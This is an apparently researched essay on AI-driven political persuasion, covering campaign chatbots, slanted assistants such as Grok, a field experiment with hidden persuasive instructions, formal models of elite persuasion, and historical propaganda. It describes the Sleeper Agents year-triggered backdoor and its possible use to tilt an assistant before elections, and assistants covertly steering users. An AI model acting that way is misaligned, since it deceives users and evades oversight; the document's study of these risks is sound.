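Taylor won easily, but the result does not show whether the chatbot helped. The race was so lopsided that even if every one of 10,000 repliers had changed sides, it would have made little difference. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many votes the conversations changed.

There are also few public results from other campaigns. Companies told NPR that candidates prefer not to reveal that they use the technology, both to protect their methods and because they don't know how the public will react. Republicans seem to have adopted it faster. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigns, suggests that Democrats hesitate because of AI's effects on the environment and on workers. If the Republican lead lasted, it would affect the balance between donors, because Republicans also had more of the largest donors in 2026. But a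 party can copy a rival's texting software within one election cycle, which is easier than finding a donor on the scale of Elon Musk.

Some companies that serve Democrats think AI could also hurt the campaigns that use it. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which makes organising tools for progressives, warned that voters could lead a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Using the software safely therefore costs more than its low price, because someone has to watch for this. A rich campaign can pay staff to do it, but a small one that adopted AI because it had no staff can't.

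### Letters to legislators

Donors can also try to influence officials directly. One traditional method is to generate letters that appear to come from constituents. Legislators can spot most organised letter campaigns because the letters are nearly identical, but a language model can write thousands of letters that all differ.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice when emails were written by AI. In a 2020 field experiment, published in 2023, they sent 7,132 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, then a leading model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails about two percentage points less often, a small but statistically significant difference. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

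The experiment shows that machine-written letters can pass as real ones, but not that they change policy. Kreps and Kriner measured replies, not votes, and an office may send a polite answer to a letter that nobody there found persuasive. The later experiments in which AI beat expert debaters don't show an effect on policy either, because they tested members of the public, who can change their minds about a policy without having to think about party leaders, donors and the next election, as a legislator must.

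AI-written letters to legislators could favour the wealthy even if they persuade no one. A letter carries weight partly because it takes effort to write, so a hundred letters suggest that at least a hundred people care. If a lobbying group can use AI to produce ten thousand for a few dollars, legislators have good reason to trust their mail less. Ordinary people would then lose one of their cheapest ways of being heard, while rich donors would still have lobbyists, private meetings and campaign money.

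AI can help people without money here too. Someone who struggles to write in English can send a clear letter, and a small charity that can't afford to have a lawyer read a bill can still draft comments on it. Whether they benefit depends on officials being able to tell real senders from invented ones. An office can ask for a home address or phone a sample of the people who wrote, but calls take staff time, and a large number of letters could overwhelm a small staff.

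## Political slant in the assistants people already use

A campaign that pays for chatbot conversations spends nearly all the money on finding people willing to talk, whereas the company behind a popular assistant already has people using it. About half of American adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them every day. Whoever controls a model could slant the answers those people get for almost nothing per person, and could reach people who would never click on a political advertisement.

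*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuasion than human sources.

An assistant can mislead a voter because it makes an error, such as giving the wrong election date, because it has an unintended lean and its answers consistently favour one side, or because someone is deliberately steering it. Only deliberate steering shows that whoever controls the assistant is using that power, but an unintended lean could change just as many votes, and a voter usually can't tell the two apart from a single answer.

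### Where slant can enter

| Place | How it can tilt an answer | Who can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from text in which one side's views are more common | Staff who choose the text; anyone who publishes enough of it |
| Post-training | Raters or written guidelines reward answers that lean one way | The company's managers, researchers and contractors |
| System prompt | Standing instructions tell the model what to say or avoid | Anyone with permission to edit them, possibly a single employee |
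| Choice of sources | A web search returns mostly one side's material | The company; publishers that block AI; parties that write for it |
| Refusals | The model answers questions about one side and declines those about the other | The company, sometimes because a government requires it |

The system prompt is the quickest of these to change. It is a set of instructions the company adds to every conversation, usually without showing them to users. An employee can add a sentence and change the model's answers the same day, with no retraining.

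Slanting an assistant through post-training takes more people and computing power than giving it a written instruction, but it leaves no instruction for outsiders to find. Post-training can also create a slant by accident. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that post-trained models leaned more towards the Democratic presidential candidate than their base versions did. The companies' guidelines or their raters' preferences may have caused this, but outsiders can't easily check.

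Training can also produce a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular time. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A political use is still hypothetical, but whoever controls an assistant could in principle use the same method to make it favour one side only in the weeks before an election, after outside testers had finished with it.

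Outsiders have more influence over an assistant's sources than over anything else that shapes its answers. A model's training data has a cutoff date, so the model has to search the web for recent news about candidates, as Anthropic explains in an account of its election safeguards. The search results depend on what publishers and parties make available, and foreign governments have also tried to plant material in training data.

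An owner can order any of these changes, and an insider may be able to make some of them without permission. A government can make demands through laws, contracts or threats. The company then still runs the model but no longer has full control over its answers.

### Grok's instructions

The clearest public cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built and offers on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

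Velez and colleagues note that in May, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but xAI never publicly identified who had changed the prompt.

In July, after Musk complained that Grok repeated left-wing views, xAI officially changed its instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times tested successive versions of the prompt on a set of political questions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to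 the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

Someone deliberately changed Grok's instructions in all three cases, but often didn't get the result they wanted. Adding a sentence to a system prompt is a crude way to change a model's behavior, because the sentence interacts with everything the model has already learned. Users also noticed the worst changes quickly. That is only mildly reassuring, because the known cases are the ones people noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often a company makes a subtler change successfully.

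### What governments ask for

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Companies can partly satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

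The order covers only the AI that the government buys. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to build one model for both the government and the public, and the officials who judge whether that model is neutral work for a politician. The same month, Missouri's attorney general also pressured AI companies, demanding records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta and complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

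China directly regulates what chatbots tell the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical document from 2024 sets out tests for these principles. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of those it gets in testing. They must also keep at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. To comply, a developer therefore has to build a model that discusses Chinese politics in an acceptable way rather than one that avoids the subject.

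These rules can affect people outside China who use Chinese open-weight models, perhaps through an app whose developer doesn't say where the model came from. But in February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

### Early experiments on slanted assistants

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and set it to favour one side. These participants wrote posts closer to the assistant's side, and their own opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

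*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which they had. They then gave opinions on unfamiliar political topics or decided how to divide a public budget. Their opinions and budget decisions tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own.

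*Hidden Persuaders* tested three models that nobody had told to take sides. After 935 registered voters each had five exchanges with one of the models about the 2024 presidential candidates, Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Among neutral voters, the size of the shift was related to how far the model's answers leaned towards Biden. The study compared the same people before and after the exchanges, so something other than the lean may have caused part of the change. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary assistant could influence votes unintentionally.

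People who suspect an assistant of bias are harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans each discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, on a topic where they disagreed with most economists. Participants who had first read that ChatGPT's training favoured the opposing party changed their minds less. Such a warning would protect people from a slanted assistant, but in this experiment it made them less likely to accept a well-supported correction.

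### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of conversation. Someone who controlled a model would usually have to influence people who had come for help with something else. The best evidence on how well that works comes from the field experiment that Velez and colleagues ran from June to October 2026.

1. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and invited them to use a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants. People could import their preferences from an assistant they already used.
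2. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it.
3. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. Another 1,106 had the ordinary assistant.
4. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

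During the eight weeks, participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then to make its case in one or two sentences, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, the model was not to raise the subject.

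The researchers picked UBI because they expected opinions about it to change easily. Politicians seldom discuss it, it has supporters in both parties, and it relates to everyday worries about money. People in the AI industry have also taken an interest in it, so a company might want to promote it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
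| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on paying every adult $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and it met the usual threshold for statistical significance because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for a shift in only one direction. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question about UBI, detected no effect.

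One reason is that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up UBI. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested money-related topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

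But scarcity explains only part of the result. After adjusting for people who never encountered the assigned argument, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who did, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to make its arguments. The top third encountered 2.4 times as many arguments as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

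The arguments may have been too brief. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The average participant had a little over two such conversations in eight weeks, for a total of roughly 120 words. That is more than half as much text as in the open conversation, but the effect was about a tenth as large.

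A test earlier in the study makes it unlikely that the assistant was bad at covert persuasion. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. A similar hidden instruction told the assistant to present social media favourably to some participants, while others received a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the UBI effect. A hidden slant can therefore work fairly well when people are already discussing the subject.

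Participants given the covertly persuasive assistant were more likely than those given the ordinary one to describe their assistant as biased and as trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion could therefore lose a company customers. The evidence is fairly weak, because each difference was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. These participants also trusted the assistant as much as the others did, and there was no detectable drop in how much they used it.

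### What the experiment leaves open

Whoever controls an assistant could slant its answers on many subjects instead of one. Velez and colleagues cite a sample of American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The user presumably raised the subject in most of those, so the assistant wouldn't have to introduce it. A broad slant would also give outside auditors more answers to check.

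Longer use might matter too. Participants' trust in the assistant rose slightly during the first four weeks, and people may keep the same commercial assistant for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing, but they were too imprecise to rule out slow growth. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. It is therefore unclear whether the effect lasts.

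The researchers also tested only a restrained instruction in the system prompt. A company could train a model to persuade or feed it one-sided search results, and either might work better. On the other hand, participants were paid to use the assistant often, and the researchers added features to create opportunities for persuasion. Opinions about a familiar candidate would probably be much harder to change than opinions about a basic income.

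A tiny effect on enough people could matter in a race as close as Florida's in 2000, which 269 switched votes would have reversed. Suppose that a quarter of the state's six million voters had used one company's assistant every day, and that half of them opposed the candidate it favoured. A one-point shift among those 750,000 people would have switched 7,500 votes, although the one-point estimate is compatible with zero. If a presidential vote were ten times as hard to move as an opinion on UBI, the number would fall to 750. If the company also had only a third of those assistant users, it would fall to 250, slightly too few to reverse the result.

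Ordinary campaigning costs roughly $100 per changed vote, so winning 250 votes that way would cost about $25,000. A company that wanted to help a candidate could legally give far more than that to a super PAC without risking its reputation. On these figures, covert steering through an assistant's passing remarks is a poor way to win votes, although whoever controls the assistant might value the secrecy or want to change opinions that campaigns don't address.

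### Voters who ask for advice

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it a chance to influence their vote, which the assistant in the field experiment rarely had. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October 2026 were using chatbots for information about the coming elections. Of these, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions for deciding whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people.

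Records of actual conversations suggest less demand for advice. In the September sample of Claude conversations, about 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May, and that only 3% of those ended in advice. In states with May primaries, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20%.

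The share of conversations about voting understates the share of users who ask about it, because someone might use an assistant a hundred times and ask only once. But even if each user had 65 conversations, the average for the covert group over eight weeks, a rate of 0.01% of conversations would mean that fewer than one user in 100 asked for a recommendation. Some of the people in Pew's survey probably wanted help thinking through a choice rather than a recommendation.

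NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. A slanted answer could matter most in these races, because voters know little about the candidates.

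Some assistants do name a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The advice followed from her stated goal, so it isn't clear evidence of slant. A model that mainly tells users what they want to hear may not shift votes. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on behaviour, told NPR that such a model could leave people more confident in what they already thought without teaching them much.

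### Errors in voting information

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong. How often they get facts wrong depends heavily on the test. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common questions about subjects such as registration and polling places. Between late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT's rate of factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero and Google's from 6.9% to zero, although answers often left out things voters needed to know.

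The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Questions about current politics are probably harder than questions about how to register to vote.

Most of these errors don't obviously favour a party, but they can affect some voters more than others. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, describes a study of six assistants by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In English, 29% of answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, compared with 55% in Spanish. If Spanish speakers tend to vote differently from other voters, bad information about how to vote could change an election result even if the model has no political slant.

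### When the sources lean

An experiment during Japan's general election in February 2026 shows how a political slant can arise without anyone at an AI company intending it. Miyazaki and Hall created 36,300 imaginary voter profiles and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support. For profiles with left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held similar positions.

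When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, so the models didn't simply lean left. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, identifies the models' sources as the likely cause of the left lean. Japan's major newspapers block AI systems from reading their sites, mainly to protect their copyright, while the Communist Party publishes its newspaper openly. The models often cited the party's material as if it were ordinary journalism. Other parties could respond by publishing more material for AI to find.

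Sources also seem to explain much of the partisan split between Grok and GPT in a study of the American midterms. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) adds that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

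Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), gives the full counts for the 479 main races, which Convovo put to each model three times. GPT refused 313 times out of 1,437 and Grok 375 times. With refusals and other candidates included, GPT still chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok the Republican 66% of the time.

Both models could search the web, but they relied on different material. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and posts from X in 41%. When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to choose all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That suggests its search results had led it to choose, although supplying the names and parties may also have contributed to the refusals.

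Few voters would have seen these answers, because Convovo used the interface that the companies sell to developers. When it put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to answer. One test also would not establish how a model behaves over a whole campaign. In 2024, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July to November, and Kulp (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with candidates shifted during that time.

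Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Convovo also found extra instructions in some of the requests to Grok, which its researchers hadn't written and couldn't normally see. These instructions may have been harmless technical additions. But as long as outsiders can't see all the instructions a model receives, or how the company chooses its sources, a test like this can measure a political lean but can't establish whether anyone intended it.

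## How those in power could use AI persuasion to stay there

People in office can persuade the public in ways that donors can't. A government can decide what schools teach, run broadcasters and, as in China, tell companies what their chatbots may say. Rulers who want to stay in power could use these powers to keep winning elections, to change what the public wants, or to weaken the courts, journalists and officials who could stop them.

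| Route to entrenchment | Whom the rulers must persuade | How long the effect must last |
|---|---|---|
| Winning repeated elections | Enough voters to decide close races | A few weeks before each election |
| Shaping what the public wants | A large part of the public | Years |
| Weakening courts, press and officials | Legislators and officials, or enough of the public to tolerate it | Until the change takes effect |

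AI conversations look best suited to winning elections, because about a third of their effect can last a month. But rulers have to win again every few years, against opponents who can use the same models. Rulers would be safer if they changed what people want, because they could then win fair elections.

Persuasion has to work only briefly for an attack on the courts or the press to succeed. If a legislature votes once to give up its powers, it may be unable to take them back if its members later change their minds. Persuasion that fades within months could therefore have permanent effects. Nobody has tested whether AI can sway legislators on such a vote.

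### When rulers can pay to move opinion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, works out mathematically what rulers would do if AI made public opinion cheap to change. The model has a ruling "elite", which may be selfish or well-meaning, and a public that is divided over two policies, 0 and 1. Each period goes as follows:

1. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1, and everyone else supports policy 0.
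2. The elite finds out which policy it wants this time. Circumstances change, so it may want the other one later.
3. It can pay to raise or lower *p*.
4. The policy with more than half the public behind it takes effect. If *p* is exactly one half, the elite chooses.
5. The elite gains a benefit *H* if it gets the policy it wanted. The new value of *p* carries over to the next period.

The cost of moving opinion is convex, which means that each extra point costs more than the one before. Kunievsky's reason is that a small group is much easier to persuade than a whole society. In the simulations, the cost is *kx*², where *x* is the size of the shift as a fraction of the public and *k* sets how expensive persuasion is. An elite that cares only about the current period will never pay more than *H*, so the furthest it will move opinion is:

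furthest worthwhile shift = √(*H* ÷ *k*)

The table compares expensive and cheap persuasion when *H* is 1.

| | *k* = 25 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 10-point shift | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Cost of a 20-point shift | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Cost of a 50-point shift | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| Furthest worthwhile shift | 20 points | 50 points |

Suppose the elite wants policy 1 and only 35% of the public supports it. The elite needs another 15 points to reach 50%, which at *k* = 25 cost 25 × 0.15², or 0.56. That is less than the benefit of 1, so the elite goes ahead. If support had started at 25%, the cost would have been 1.56 and the elite would not have tried. At *k* = 4 it could win enough support from any starting point, although with a unanimously opposed public the cost would equal the benefit.

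Persuasion costs about a sixth as much at *k* = 4 as at *k* = 25, but an elite can move opinion only two and a half times as far. To move opinion twice as far, it needs the cost to fall by three quarters. If costs really rise this steeply with the size of the shift, cheaper AI increases rulers' influence by less than the fall in price suggests.

### Why a lone elite prefers a divided public

Kunievsky proves that in this model, an elite with no rivals pushes opinion closer to an even split whenever it moves opinion at all. This is because a divided public is easy to swing if the elite later wants the other policy.

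For example, suppose persuasion is expensive (*k* = 25), and 65% of the public and the elite both support policy 1. The elite is equally likely to want either policy in the next period, and it cares as much about that period as about this one. If it does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of later having to shift opinion by 15 points at a cost of 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. If it spends 0.06 now to lower support for policy 1 to 60%, the later shift would be only 10 points and cost 0.25. The expected total is then about 0.19, so the elite saves a third by weakening support for a policy it currently favours.

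Over many periods, opinion drifts towards an even split and stays there if it reaches one. Cheaper persuasion makes each step towards that split larger. An elite may still leave a nearly unanimous public alone, because dividing it would cost too much.

Kunievsky calls this polarisation, but uses the word only to mean how evenly the public is split. Two halves that mildly disagree about a road scheme therefore count as fully polarised. The model does not include hostility between the two sides.

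The result also depends on the elite being unsure what it will want in future. A government might favour an alliance one year and need to abandon it the next. But a ruling group that wants to protect its wealth or stay in office usually wants the same thing every year. If the elite in the example knew it would always want policy 1, it would have no reason to change its 65% majority. The incentive to divide opinion is therefore much weaker for rulers who are protecting one particular policy than for rulers who want to be able to change course.

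### What changes when there is a rival

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in power and face the same costs of persuasion. An even split in public opinion is now dangerous for the governing elite, because its rival can shift opinion at the same cost. The governing elite may prefer to push opinion so far to one side that the rival won't find it worth pushing back. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. They begin where public support is one half plus or minus the largest shift an elite would find worth its cost.

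At *k* = 25, that means 30% or 70% support. A rival facing 70% support for policy 1 would have to spend its entire benefit to lower that support to 50%, so it gains nothing by trying. At *k* = 4, the same protection requires 0% or 100% support.

Suppose that 60% of the public supports policy 1, and that the first elite wants this policy now but is again equally likely to want either policy next time. The table shows the first elite's total expected gain over two periods, one under each elite, without discounting the future.

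| First elite's choice | *k* = 25 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push support far enough to stop the rival | 1.25 (at 70%) | 0.86 (at 100%) |

Locking in the policy is worthwhile for the first elite when persuasion is expensive, but not when it is cheap, because the elite would then have to persuade everyone. If the cost of persuasion, *k*, fell below 4, the rival could profitably reverse even unanimous public opinion. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, high costs also keep opinion on one side, while low costs bring it to an even split, with both elites continuing to shift it back and forth.

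If both sides have equally cheap persuasion, neither can make a policy permanent through public opinion alone. The danger is greater when only one side has cheap persuasion. If the first elite had a *k* of 4 and its rival had a *k* of 25, the first could push support from 60% to 70% at a cost of 0.04, and the rival still couldn't afford to reverse it. Kunievsky doesn't model unequal costs, but this example follows from the same formula. The leading public models persuade about equally well, so a large gap in costs would more likely come from control of a channel, such as a state broadcaster or the only permitted chatbot, than from a better model.

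### Where the model departs from politics

The model assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it, but in experiments it mostly moves back. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If an elite pushed support from 60% to 70% and only 14% of that gain lasted, support would be 61.4% when the rival took over. The rival could then reverse the majority at a cost of about 0.32, well under its benefit of 1. To hold support at 70%, the first elite would have to keep spending on persuasion, which is easier for a government with a permanent channel to the public than for one that depends on occasional campaigns.

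In the model, only the governing elite can persuade anyone. Kunievsky justifies this by assuming that governments have much more influence over opinion than their opponents do. That is reasonable for a dictatorship that owns the radio stations, but in most democracies the opposition can answer immediately. The cost of persuading the public would then depend on how hard the opposition campaigns.

In the model, the elites also alternate in office regardless of public opinion, which decides only which policy takes effect. The model can therefore show how elites might entrench a policy, but not how a party would use persuasion to stay in power. A party that could lose office by losing its majority would have a strong reason to keep that majority large, which might outweigh the advantages of a divided public.

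Nobody has measured *k* for a real country either. Researchers have never observed AI shifting a whole population by anything close to 20 points. AI has produced shifts that large only in experiments, among people who had just finished talking with a chatbot. Kunievsky's results are best read as an account of what rulers would want to do with cheap persuasion, because the model assumes that they could do it.

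### German radio before and after Hitler took office

History offers better evidence of what happens when a government controls an important source of information. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) draws on two sudden changes in what German radio broadcast.

Until 1929 the stations mostly carried music, lectures and other non-political programmes. The government then added political news that favoured it, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and used them in the campaign for the election that March. The researchers used the position and power of the transmitters to calculate the radio signal's strength in each place, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

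| Election | Who controlled political radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio hurt the Nazis under one controller and helped them under another, so a difference in politics between radio owners and everyone else is unlikely to explain the results. Reception also had no effect on the outcomes the researchers checked from before political broadcasts began.

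Radio's effect of 2.9 points after five weeks is large for political persuasion, and about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933. Radio had this effect even though the Nazis aimed their propaganda mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a set. The Nazis' nationalist allies won about 8% of the vote, so without radio the two together might have fallen just short of a majority.

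But radio was only one of the Nazis' tools in that election. After the Reichstag fire in February, they suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and their supporters violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. Later in March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler issue decrees without consulting it. By the summer the Nazis had banned all other parties and closed every independent newspaper. Persuasion helped them win votes, but they became nearly impossible to remove because they used those votes, together with force, to destroy the institutions that could have stopped them.

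A government can dominate the newest medium and still lose. Germany's democratic government controlled political radio for more than three years and kept its most dangerous opponents off it. The broadcasts seem to have reduced the Nazi vote, but the party's share of the vote still rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, during a severe economic depression.

Adena and colleagues also studied the effects of radio once the dictatorship was secure. Nazi broadcasts increased the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified from sources such as records of pogroms during the Black Death. In places with little such history, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters.

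That reversal means at least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other. If listeners had only learned from the broadcasts that they could attack Jews without punishment, the propaganda might have had no effect in tolerant places, but it shouldn't have made people there less willing to take part. Rulers who broadcast one message to everyone therefore risk strengthening their opponents. A chatbot could reduce that risk by adjusting its arguments to each listener, although personalisation has added little to persuasion in experiments so far.

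### What new schoolbooks did to Chinese students

Adults could switch off the radio, but schools hold young people's attention for years and test them on what they learn. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school politics course with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether it worked.

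Provinces adopted the course in different years, and only for students just starting high school. Two students from the same province who began a year apart could therefore have studied entirely different books. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old and new books, adjusting for general differences between provinces and between year groups. About 94% of the students correctly picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used, so the reform had happened as planned.

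Students who had taken the new course trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes had moved about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general didn't change, so the course hadn't simply made them more trusting.

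Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who held a view after taking the course, among those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of them. Most of the earlier estimates they cite for television and radio are between 3% and 8%.

The new course didn't achieve everything the government wanted. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, possibly because they saw it as a threat to economic growth. They made fewer risky investments, which fits their greater scepticism about markets, but their political activity was about the same. A wider survey of educated Chinese adults suggests that trust may affect later behaviour. People who trusted local officials more were less likely to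 have joined a protest or refused to pay taxes. From this, the researchers estimate that the course could make students 15% to 20% less likely to do either. The estimate assumes that trust itself makes people less likely to do these things, which a survey can't establish.

Students at China's leading university had learned their schoolbooks exceptionally well, which might exaggerate the effect, but they also have a reputation for being critical of the government. They knew the Party had approved the books, and they could find other views online, yet many still changed their minds. Rulers evidently don't need to hide where a message comes from or block every alternative.

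The effects also lasted into university, and were about as large among students who had left school earlier. This is the strongest evidence that a government can move opinion for years. The shift was smaller than the immediate effect of one open chatbot conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but several times larger than the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument. A government that wanted lasting changes in opinion might therefore do better to put AI tutors in classrooms than to slip political remarks into adults' chatbots. Nobody has tested political persuasion by an AI tutor over several years, and it is unclear whether one would change opinions more than a textbook does.

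### Could AI make entrenched power permanent?

Past rulers lost power because they died, ran out of money, fell out with their armies or lost a war. Some researchers argue that AI could remove several of these threats, and that persuasion would help rulers reach that point.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. It gives three causes that could reinforce one another: seizures of power by people who control AI systems, extreme wealth, and "epistemic interference", which makes it harder for everyone else to understand what is happening and organise against it. Persuasion falls mainly under the third.

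One form of interference would be biased advice. If events move quickly, people may rely on AI to explain them, and its explanations may favour the company that built it. In the profile's invented example, set in 2032, a president proposes blocking a merger between two giant AI companies. Citizens consult their AI advisers, most of which were built by those two companies, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger is good for the country. Another form would be an intensive campaign aimed at each member of Congress separately, with personal arguments, offers of money and AI help with re-election.

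80,000 Hours calls interference the least studied of the three causes and concludes that it probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself. Most of its reasons for expecting such power to last have little to do with persuasion. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose their force. An AI government could also keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator died.

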